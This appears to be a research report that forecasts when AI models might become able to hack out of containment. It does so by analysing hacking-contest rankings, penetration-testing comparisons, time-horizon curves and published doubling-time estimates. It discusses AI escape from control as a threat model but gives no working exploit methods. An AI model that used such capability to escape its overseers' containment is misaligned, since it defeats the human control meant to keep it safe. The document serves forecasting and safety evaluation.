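| March 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | Work alone; developers stopped the best agent after three hours | Best agent 859th, 20 of 62 tasks | Petrov and Volkov |
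| March 2025 | Regional student defence final | 9 teams | Use command-line tools; no physical devices to defend | 6th | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | PlaidCTF | Open, expert level | Make repeated attempts | No tasks solved | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | Airbnb | About 180 teams | Compete as an invited entrant | 39th, 15 of 30 tasks | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | NeuroGrid | 1,078 active teams | Work under human oversight | Best assisted team 32 of 36 tasks | Help Net Security |
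| Spring 2026 | BSidesSF | 688 teams | Run several models in parallel | 1st on speed, level with 15 others on points | Shapira |
| April 2026 | National student defence final | 11 teams | Run up to 32 agents with little human help | 7th | The Star |
| July 2026 | Codegate final | 3,333 participants in the whole event | Compete as a separate entrant | 18th in the general division | 유 |

The models in these contests are older than the two that beat AISI's hardest cyber range in December, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

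### What a rank can tell a forecaster

A competition ranking shows only how the entrants performed relative to one another, but forecasting escape requires knowing how hard a task the winner could have solved.

Suppose a contest has 20 tasks. Nineteen would take a good player an hour or less each, and the last would take a week. A model that finishes the 19 in ten minutes will rank very high, whether the last task is slightly too hard for it or far beyond it. Escaping from a well-maintained system is probably more like the last task. Something similar happened in Palisade's contest, where every AI team failed the task that the fewest human teams solved (about 14 percent). A perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a team's ability either. At BSidesSF, 16 teams solved every task, so the contest couldn't measure how much more they could do.

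Rank also depends heavily on who entered. Claude finished in the top 3 percent at PicoCTF and scored zero at PlaidCTF less than a month apart. In one contest, CAI was in the top 5 percent of registered teams but only the top 13 percent of those that solved anything. What counts as a team also varies. Georgia Tech notes that one roster at the 2026 DEF CON final, called Blue Water, combined members of six teams.

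Organisers can favour AI or human competitors through their choice of tasks. Palisade picked tasks that suited its agents. According to uzyn (2026), in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*, the organisers of a DEF CON event in Singapore in April 2026 worked hard to keep language models from solving their tasks easily.

Speed and parallel attempts can raise a model's rank without enabling it to solve harder problems. In Palisade's contest, the Anthropic researcher running Claude started it 32 minutes late. Claude came 30th, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Several copies of Claude were already working on different tasks at once. Teams can also pay for more parallel work, and Macaulay and colleagues mention one that reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI credits at a single event. Parallel work is a fair advantage for forecasting purposes, since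 developers do run models in huge numbers. But it helps most when there are many moderately hard tasks to share out, and contests award many points for those.

A series of ranks could still show progress if the contest and the entrants stayed much the same. The student defence competitions come closest to meeting this condition. Claude placed 6th of 9 in a regional final in 2025, and Anthropic's agents placed 7th of 11 in the national final a year later, where every student team had won its region. Holding roughly the same position against a stronger field suggests improvement. However, the software around the models had changed, and at the national final two attackers were assigned to the AI team while others attacked the students. The regional contest had become a fairer test by 2026. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes 30 to 40 Claude agents defending the same infrastructure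 as the student teams.

The human baseline is also changing as teams adopt AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents. If human teams keep adopting better models, an AI that competes alone could improve every year without rising in the rankings. Some organisers have responded by banning AI. LakeCTF, run by the Swiss university EPFL, banned it completely from its ten-team final in 2026, which preserves a measure of human skill but leaves no AI result to compare with it.

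### The case for fresh tasks

Contests have a clear advantage over benchmarks. As Anthropic points out, organisers write new tasks for each event, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

Milner and colleagues cite results from CTFusion, a system that connects AI agents to live contests. Agents solved 14.4 percent of tasks on a much-reused university benchmark but only 6.3 percent in live competitions. One agent's benchmark score rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent when it was allowed to search the web, and Shapira adds that the logs contained 63 cases in which the agent directly copied a flag. Memory and copying may not explain the whole gap between benchmark and live results, because the live tasks may also have been harder. Still, a solve in a live contest is better evidence of skill than one on an old benchmark.

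Contests aren't a good basis for a growth curve. They replace their tasks, which avoids the leaks that affect a fixed benchmark over time but makes results harder to compare across years. In Hack The Box's yearly event, two teams solved everything in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The tasks, entrants and tools all changed over those years, and their effects can't be separated in the data.

A new task may not require a new idea, either. Macaulay and colleagues note that a contest task is often based on a real flaw that a researcher found elsewhere and rebuilt for others to practise on. A model may therefore have already learned the method, even if the task is new to it.

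### Professionals on a live network

Researchers can control more of the conditions than contest organisers usually do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals each received $2,000 and had about ten hours, so the team counted only the first ten hours of the agents' work.

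For each flaw a participant reported, the team added two numbers:

score = technical complexity + severity weight

The severity weight ran from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Technical complexity covered both finding the flaw and exploiting it, and participants lost points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

The team's own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Nine of ARTEMIS's 11 reports were valid. The scoring formula doesn't seem to have raised its rank much, because it would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. This version of ARTEMIS combined models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Another version, which used only GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and came seventh of the 15 ranked participants.

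On the real network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS and 19.4 inside CyAgent, a simpler agent program. The same two combinations scored 48.6 and 45.9 percent on Cybench, so a forecast from those scores would have predicted similar results on the network. Each combination ran only once on the network, which isn't much evidence, but the gap suggests that a benchmark can miss large differences in how well agents handle a real network.

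ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the professionals found, partly because it struggled with graphical interfaces. The team then gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. It evidently had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them, so tests that supply the flaw may overstate an AI's ability to escape through an unknown one. The comparison also had few participants, and IT staff who knew about the study approved actions they would normally have blocked.

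### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) compared AI attackers with AI defenders rather than with people. Two AI teams played 23 matches of 15 minutes, each team with one attacking and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had identical vulnerable machines. Each defender had full administrative access to its own team's machine, while each attacker started with only the address of the other team's.

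Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3 percent), and attackers gained initial access in 13 (28.3 percent). A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. But the defenders' advantage disappeared under more realistic criteria for success. They repaired a flaw and kept their services fully available in 11 cases (23.9 percent), and they also kept the attacker out in only seven cases (15.2 percent).

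Neither of these lower figures differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, but there were too few matches to conclude that attack and defence are equally hard. The data are compatible with attackers being 22 percentage points ahead of the 23.9 percent figure or 14 points behind it. The 15-minute limit probably also held attackers back, since only one of the 46 teams gained full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results don't measure fully autonomous work.

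### Novices with chatbots and agents without novices

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for AISI by the US research institute RAND, began with a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. AI chatbots from August 2025 gave them no statistically significant advantage. Even with a chatbot and eight hours, participants almost never solved the harder tasks.

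In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported a retest of the same tasks in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They used Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands itself, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process froze. In one solve, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

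RAND's two results don't show how much models improved in the months between them, because RAND changed the model and also replaced a person consulting a chatbot with an agent that could act on its own. Macaulay and colleagues conclude from published benchmarks that adding agent software has made a bigger difference than moving from one generation of models to the next. Without a test of the August 2025 models as agents, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from better models, and a growth curve drawn through the two results would probably be too steep.

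## How is a hacking task's difficulty expressed in human working time?

Researchers usually measure a hacking task's difficulty by the working time a human expert would need to complete it. To draw a growth curve that lasts more than a year or two, they need a measure that carries over from one set of tasks to the next. Benchmark scores and competition ranks don't carry over because they depend on which tasks the benchmark contains and who entered the competition. The research non-profit METR introduced the working-time method for software work in March 2025, and others applied it to hacking within months.

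### The time-horizon method

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, from multiple-choice questions that take seconds to projects that take up to 30 hours, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. It then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

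P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and exp is the exponential function. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, rises by one each time its input doubles, so going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. The fit finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures, and plotting h against models' release dates gives the growth curve.

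Researchers can use the same curve to find the task length for any other success rate. METR's headline figure uses 50 percent, the easiest point to estimate reliably. AISI focuses on 80 percent in its hacking tests. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes, so it expects the model to succeed four times in five on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks similar to AISI's own, attempted under its usual token limit.

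The hours in a time horizon describe how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can work without help (METR, 2026). A model that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person.

### Whose time counts

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a hobby project, applied the method to 552 hacking tasks from five collections. Peters completed some of the shortest tasks by hand. For longer tasks, the only measured times were the first-solve times of the 40 Cybench tasks, which record how long the fastest team in the original competition took to submit the flag. Peters estimated the rest, mostly with help from a language model. As a software engineer without a hacking background, Peters relied heavily on that help for the longer and more complex tasks.

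First-solve times tend to understate how long a task takes a typical professional. If 300 teams attempt a task that would take that professional five hours, the fastest team might finish in one, perhaps with several members working together. First-solve times can also overstate a task's length, since a team that does three other tasks first will post a late time on the fourth even if it solves it quickly. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50 percent horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. Understatement was probably the larger error in that estimate, and Peters agreed with a reader that relying on the fastest team's time could explain a significant part of the gap.

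Hack The Box measures how long the median participant takes from first opening a task to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov used those times from one contest to estimate AI's 50 percent horizon at about an hour. The estimate changed with the share of human teams they counted as experts but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

Timing people from when they open a task to when they submit an answer can make the task look too long, because the clock keeps running while they sleep or work on something else. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges in attacking AI systems, seems to contain extreme cases. People took an average of 41.6 hours on one challenge, yet 82 percent of them solved it, and several models needed only about a minute. Two other challenges have human averages above 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Those figures probably include a lot of time spent on other things,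 and a time horizon fitted to them would be far too long.

Paying professionals to do the tasks gives better data. Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which recruited ten professional hackers for its own study. It paid them about $10,000 in total, according to Peters's grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The hackers calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452*. Lyptus found 50 percent horizons of 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. Each model had a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

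The increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours in less than a year isn't all progress, since Lyptus also used different human times and added tasks based on flaws in real software.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks. For the rest, it uses expert estimates, which could be too high or too low. Such estimates can vary, as AISI gave 14 expert hours for the cyber range "The Last Ones" in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and roughly 20 in its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

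Even careful timing is biased if researchers keep only the successful attempts. Suppose three experts try a task, and one finishes in four hours while the other two give up after ten. METR's method would record four hours, even though most experts would apparently need longer. Only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on METR's two collections of longer tasks, so the recorded times for the hardest tasks are probably too short, which would make a model that solves them look less capable than it is.

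The choice of expert can matter even more. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of three hours on one CTF task and experts took 37 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap on real fixes to METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

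These differences matter more for a forecast of escape than for a growth curve. If every human time is five times too long, every model's horizon is also five times too long, and the doubling time doesn't change. But a forecast of escape depends on the ratio of the escape's difficulty to the model's present horizon, so both must be based on people who work at the same speed. If the horizon came from first-solve times and the escape estimate from an ordinary professional who is five times slower, the forecast would be too late by 2.3 doubling times.

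### The shortage of long tasks

Human times are scarcest for the long tasks that an escape forecast would depend on most. AISI has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and few experts have worked through any of them. The time for Cybench's 25-hour task comes from a single first solve. METR's tasks reach 30 hours, but 21 of the 169 task lengths in its first study were researchers' estimates. The share is larger in the later version, which has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of them rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no usable measurements.

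Professional hacking jobs often take longer than any of these tasks. Lin and colleagues note that most penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) last one to two weeks.

Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that METR's incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect. The commenter adds that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained, which would also make their timings less meaningful.

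Time horizons are hard to measure when a model solves nearly every task. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. A fitted curve can still produce a horizon for such a model, but the estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks and has very wide error bars. METR's enlarged suite was also nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

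### A worked example

Lyptus puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 3.2 hours. If β is 0.6, the model's 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of that, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks.

An 80 percent chance means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.31. The task therefore has to be about 39 minutes long, which is 3.2 hours halved 2.31 times.

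A 30-hour task is 3.23 doublings longer than 3.2 hours. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.94, so P = 1/(1 + exp(1.94)), or about 13 percent.

The value of β depends on which logarithm the formula uses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). This expression assumes natural logarithms, so a β of 0.6 becomes about 0.87. Using 0.6 without converting it would give 19 minutes instead of 39.

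The 13 percent figure also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time (a constant hazard). The 50 percent horizon is then the model's half-life, because the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount. If a model has a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work in a row.

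In the example, the chance of success halves with every additional 3.2 hours of human working time. A 30-hour task spans 9.4 half-lives, so the chance of success is about 0.15 percent. METR's curve gives a chance more than 80 times higher.

A constant hazard makes sense if a task is a long series of steps and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. That may describe hacking better than programming. Peters suggests that a single wrong step can break an exploit and give the attacker little feedback, whereas a programmer has more chances to find and correct a mistake.

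Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably isn't constant. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This curve, called a Weibull distribution, has an extra number k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. With that value, success on the 30-hour task is about 7 percent. (People had a k of about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on long tasks.)

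The table applies all three curves to the model in the example.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Constant hazard | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 81% | 71% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| 30 hours | 13% | 0.15% | 7% |
| 100 hours | 5% | Less than one in a billion | 0.4% |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve predict success rates within about two percentage points of each other for tasks of one to eight hours, the range that includes most of testers' longer tasks. For 100-hour tasks, the predictions differ by a factor of more than ten. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the software data slightly better, but he considers the Weibull curve somewhat more plausible before taking the data into account, and he concludes that the data don't settle which curve is right.

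The shape of the curve doesn't affect a forecast of when a model will have an even chance at a 30-hour escape, because the horizon has to grow from 3.2 hours to 30 under either curve. But developers run models in so many environments that the first escape could come long before any model has an even chance, and a forecast of that first escape depends heavily on the shape. METR's curve already gives a model with a 50 percent horizon of 3.2 hours a 13 percent chance at a 30-hour escape. With a constant hazard, a model would need a horizon of about ten hours to have the same chance, which would take more than one and a half additional doublings.

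### Tasks of the same length

The 13 percent is an average across 30-hour tasks, and the chance of success on any particular one can be much higher or lower. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so a model might solve one in eight of them nearly every time and the rest almost never.

In METR's data, repeated runs of the same model on the same task strongly tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of these groups of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if each run were an independent draw with the probability that the curve gives. If escape attempts followed the same pattern, repeated attempts on one containment system would add less to the chance of escape than the 13 percent suggests, while attempts on many different systems would add more.

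Variation between tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be 73 percent on one-hour tasks and 35 percent on ten-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 73 percent at one hour would give only about 4 percent at ten. The average is higher because the model still solves most of the easier ten-hour tasks, even though its hazard is constant within each task.

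Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this could explain any METR-type curve whose 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. The curve in the example meets that condition. Hamilton's result therefore supports Ord's revised success rates for the suite as a whole, but it doesn't show that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

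Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work given as a short task. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the biggest single cause. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason to doubt that the difficulty of a 30-hour attack is the sum of the difficulties of its parts.

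Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and it is unclear how much this distorts the published horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for variation in difficulty, but their success curves for the strongest models are nearly the same as those from a simpler fit much like METR's. A correction as large as Moss's would matter for hacking because AISI reports its horizons at 80 percent.

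### Is human time the right scale?

AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and have little trouble with others that people find hard. It still uses human time because it considers this more objective than other measures of difficulty, and because it gives a measure of autonomy that AISI can use to identify trends. Peters values the scale mainly because it is easy to explain. A policymaker who has never heard of Cybench can understand that a model completes six-minute hacking tasks half the time.

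The main alternative is to rate a task's difficulty by how few models solve it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works roughly this way. It can combine many benchmarks, but its units have no meaning outside the index, and nobody could place an escape on it before seeing which models succeed.

Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 models on 228 METR software tasks and found that how long a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for the models fairly well overall. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

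Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into hours. The scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. This makes the upward trend more credible, because the trend doesn't depend on the exact conversion into human time. However, predicting when models will manage a 30-hour escape still requires the conversion.

The link between human working time and AI success is weaker in other kinds of work. Clark describes an MIT study that collected 17,000 evaluations from workers on about 3,000 text-based job tasks. By late 2025, the best models succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that take people a week and 70 percent on tasks that take an hour. Success fell so slowly with task length that a small improvement in a model could have made its horizon several times longer. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR also found little correlation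 between human time and AI success when it tried the method on video understanding.

Hacking seems to fall in between. Peters's curves fitted about as well as researchers usually expect of this kind of model, though most of the human times were rough estimates. But tasks of equal length may differ in ways that matter for escape. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer software tasks for "messiness", which includes novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both messy and tidy ones. Rating an escape at 30 hours because an expert would need that long could therefore underestimate how hard it is for a model.

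Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. If difficulty levels off beyond a day, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, models could go from 30-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks with little real improvement. If difficulty rises more steeply, the same increase in task length could take much longer than the growth curve implies.

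## How fast is measured hacking ability growing, and how firm are the estimates?

Published estimates put the doubling time for hacking ability at 4.7 to 5.7 months for recent models, and at five to ten months when the data reach further back. All of these estimates leave out Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better in April 2026 than the trend lines implied. Researchers agree that growth is fast, but forecasting escape requires a more precise doubling time, because a difference of a few months compounds.

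### The published figures

An early estimate, from Peters (2025), was about five months. Peters tested models released between 2019 and mid-2025 on five sets of tasks, with one attempt per task and a limit of 15 or 25 actions on the CTF tasks. A straight line fitted to the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale had an R² of 0.94, meaning release date accounted for 94 percent of the variation. This close fit wouldn't reveal errors common to all the models. Most of the human times were rough estimates, and Peters was nearly certain that many of the tasks had been in the models' training data. Models searched the web for published solutions several times before Peters restricted their network access. All the longer tasks were CTF tasks, which Peters later described as a narrow slice of real offensive work.

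Lyptus Research's 2026 study addressed some of these problems by including flaws in real software and having professionals calibrate the human times. Clark quotes doubling times from it of 9.8 months for frontier models (the most capable of their time) released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The study's newest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, were above both trend lines.

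AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete half the time doubles roughly every eight months. Measured by how long an expert would need, the longest such tasks grew from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to more than an hour by the middle of 2025. AISI called eight months an estimated upper bound, so growth may be faster, and warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

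In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By the time AISI published that estimate in May, it had tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the trends for 8-month and 4.7-month doubling times.

AISI compared its result with METR's data on software tasks, which test a broader but related skill. It calculated that the 80 percent software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

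The last column of the table shows how much longer the horizon would become in two years at each rate.

| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 28 times |
| Lyptus, 2026, quoted by Clark | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 5 times |
| Lyptus, 2026, quoted by Clark | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 19 times |
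| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% | 8 months | 8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 53 times |

### The choice of starting date

Lyptus's two doubling times come from the same study and differ only in where the trend line starts. AISI's two estimates also cover different periods, so the change from eight months to 4.7 months doesn't mean that progress became nearly twice as fast between November and February. AISI's figures for how long the tasks take humans may also have changed, since the December report used experts' estimates, whereas by May AISI had timed experts on over a third of the tasks.

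Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024. That is a good reason to start there, since a forecaster presumably wants the growth rate of the kind of model now in use. But a shorter period contains fewer models to estimate from.

Over longer periods, the problem is that the slope depends heavily on the horizons of the oldest models, whose hacking ability doesn't otherwise matter for forecasting escape. Peters's 2025 estimate and Lyptus's slower one both go back to 2019, but Peters's doubling time is about half as long. The difference must come mainly from the oldest models, because Lyptus found much longer horizons for the newest ones, which would have made its doubling time shorter. If horizons had doubled every five months up to Peters's six minutes in 2025, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 would have been less than a tenth of a second. The shortest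 task in Peters's study took half a second. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder, and had only two other models from before 2024, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Estimating growth by combining results from different studies is even less reliable. Going from Peters's six minutes for an April 2025 model to Lyptus's 3.2 hours for a February 2026 model would imply five doublings in ten months, or one every two months, which is far faster than either study found.

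### The errors in AISI's estimate

AISI checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is reassuring because the fit includes few models. But every fit used the same tasks, human times and token limit, so the check can't detect errors in those.

The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might contain long tasks that models find harder or easier, which would shift the horizons in either direction. Mythos Preview's perfect score on those six is weak evidence that it would succeed 80 percent of the time on other tasks of eight to 12 hours. A model that could reliably solve 61 percent of all hacking tasks of that length, and none of the others, would still solve all of a random six about one time in 20.

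Errors in the recorded human times distort the doubling time if they grow with the length of the task. For example, if the recorded times are right for 15-minute tasks but double the true time for eight-hour tasks, a model series that seems to go from 15 minutes to eight hours has only reached four hours, which is four doublings instead of five. A measured doubling time of 4.7 months should then be 5.9 months. Such an error would be hardest to notice in AISI's longest tasks, which have the fewest human timings.

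The token limit affects the slope too. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, the trend for models from the previous year was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with the usual 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed low limit holds them back more than it does older models. AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the token limit. It didn't give a doubling time for the steeper trend, but if the same 60 percent applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and two years of growth would multiply the horizon by nearly 300 instead of 34.

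Raising the token cap makes the horizon harder to estimate. AISI reported in May that it couldn't calculate one at all without the cap, because models succeeded too often. Its summer figures for 50 million tokens come from a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when a model rarely fails. This gave a horizon of about 14 hours for the best models, two hours longer than any task in the suite, so the steeper trend depends partly on how the fit behaves outside the range of the data. The trend is still good evidence that the low cap hides some of the growth, but it doesn't establish the true rate.

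### How much the rate changes a forecast

When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over 24 months, that small difference roughly doubles the projected growth, since the horizon is multiplied by 28 at the slower rate and 58 at the faster one. AISI's two published estimates differ more, with the older rate multiplying the horizon by 8 over the same period and the newer one by 34.

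How the target is defined can matter as much. Peters wrote that six-minute horizons could reach a full week in a little over five years if they doubled every five months. At that rate, however, they would reach a 168-hour week in about four and a half years and a 40-hour working week in a little over three and a half.

AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, can be used to test the faster rate. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about five and a half doublings away. Getting there would take about 26 months at 4.7 months per doubling, and about 44 months at eight. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, dates Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026, only about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Yet Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

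Taken at face value, the trend was too slow by a factor of four. The starting point could explain part of this, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later described it as "sub-cyber-frontier". If the best model of autumn 2025 had an 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes, the predicted wait would shrink by one doubling, to 21 months. For the predicted wait to be six months, that horizon would have to be about five hours. This is very unlikely, since AISI estimated even the 50 percent horizon at only a little over an hour in mid-2025.

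The comparison also treats a perfect score on six long tasks as a 12-hour horizon. A horizon is estimated from results across the whole suite, and models that solve the longest tasks can still fail shorter ones. In its summer analysis, AISI estimated the frontier 80 percent horizon at roughly two hours under the usual token limit. An increase from 16 minutes to two hours is 2.9 doublings, which would take about 14 months at the 4.7-month rate. If Mythos Preview was the model with the two-hour horizon, the increase took about six months, or one doubling every 2.2 months.

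By this calculation, progress was a little over twice as fast as the trend, not four times as fast. The two horizons may not be perfectly comparable, because AISI could have changed its fitting method between the two estimates. Even so, the error is large for a trend that AISI had estimated only two months before Mythos Preview came out.

### A broken trend or a noisy estimate

Growth may really have sped up in April 2026, though AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the earlier trend or part of a new, faster one. The two models came from different companies and also stood out on ExploitGym and AISI's cyber ranges, so a quirk of one test suite is unlikely to explain their results.

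The other possibility is that the trend was real but poorly estimated. Some signs of faster growth predate April. The newest models in Lyptus's data, from February, were already above its trend lines. Peters notes that between August and November 2025, OpenAI's best score rose from 40 to 80 percent on CVE-Bench and from 27 to 76 percent on its own CTF tasks. Percentages don't convert directly into horizons, but these are large gains for three months. The low token limit was probably also flattening AISI's curve by then.

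Measuring task difficulty by human time may also partly explain the sharp growth. In METR's software data, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. If hacking tasks behave similarly, a modest gain in skill could considerably lengthen the time horizon of a model near 16 minutes. Measured horizons would then rise sharply for a while before growth slowed, even if skill improved steadily.

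*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how hard it is to measure a recent change in growth rate. The post fits two straight lines to scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, one before a chosen break and one after. If the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth speeds up by a factor of 1.86. If it is at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the factor is 4.28, which implies that models made about 8.6 months of progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. The post's author got about six months of progress by reading the scores directly off the graph, and wasn't sure why the two figures differed. The index covers general ability, not hacking, but AISI's curve would have the same problem because it also has few models after any plausible break.

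METR's software data show a much smaller jump. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The April jump might therefore have been mostly specific to hacking, though METR's suite was nearly saturated by then and couldn't have measured a very large gain.

A one-off jump makes every predicted date earlier by the same number of months, while a faster trend shortens longer waits by more. Suppose an escape is still five doublings away after the jump. The remaining wait is about 23 months if growth returns to 4.7 months per doubling, but 11 months if the 2.2-month pace continues.

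More data from the same suite would normally settle how fast hacking ability is growing, but models have nearly reached the suite's ceiling, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed no newer doubling time on its blog in late November 2026. On 1 December, AISI described the results on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, as a "rapid advance" since April but gave no rate. In May, it was excluding cyber ranges from its horizon estimates because it had only two. There is therefore good reason for AISI's caution that its curve is not a prediction. The evidence supports its weaker claim that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling in months, not years.

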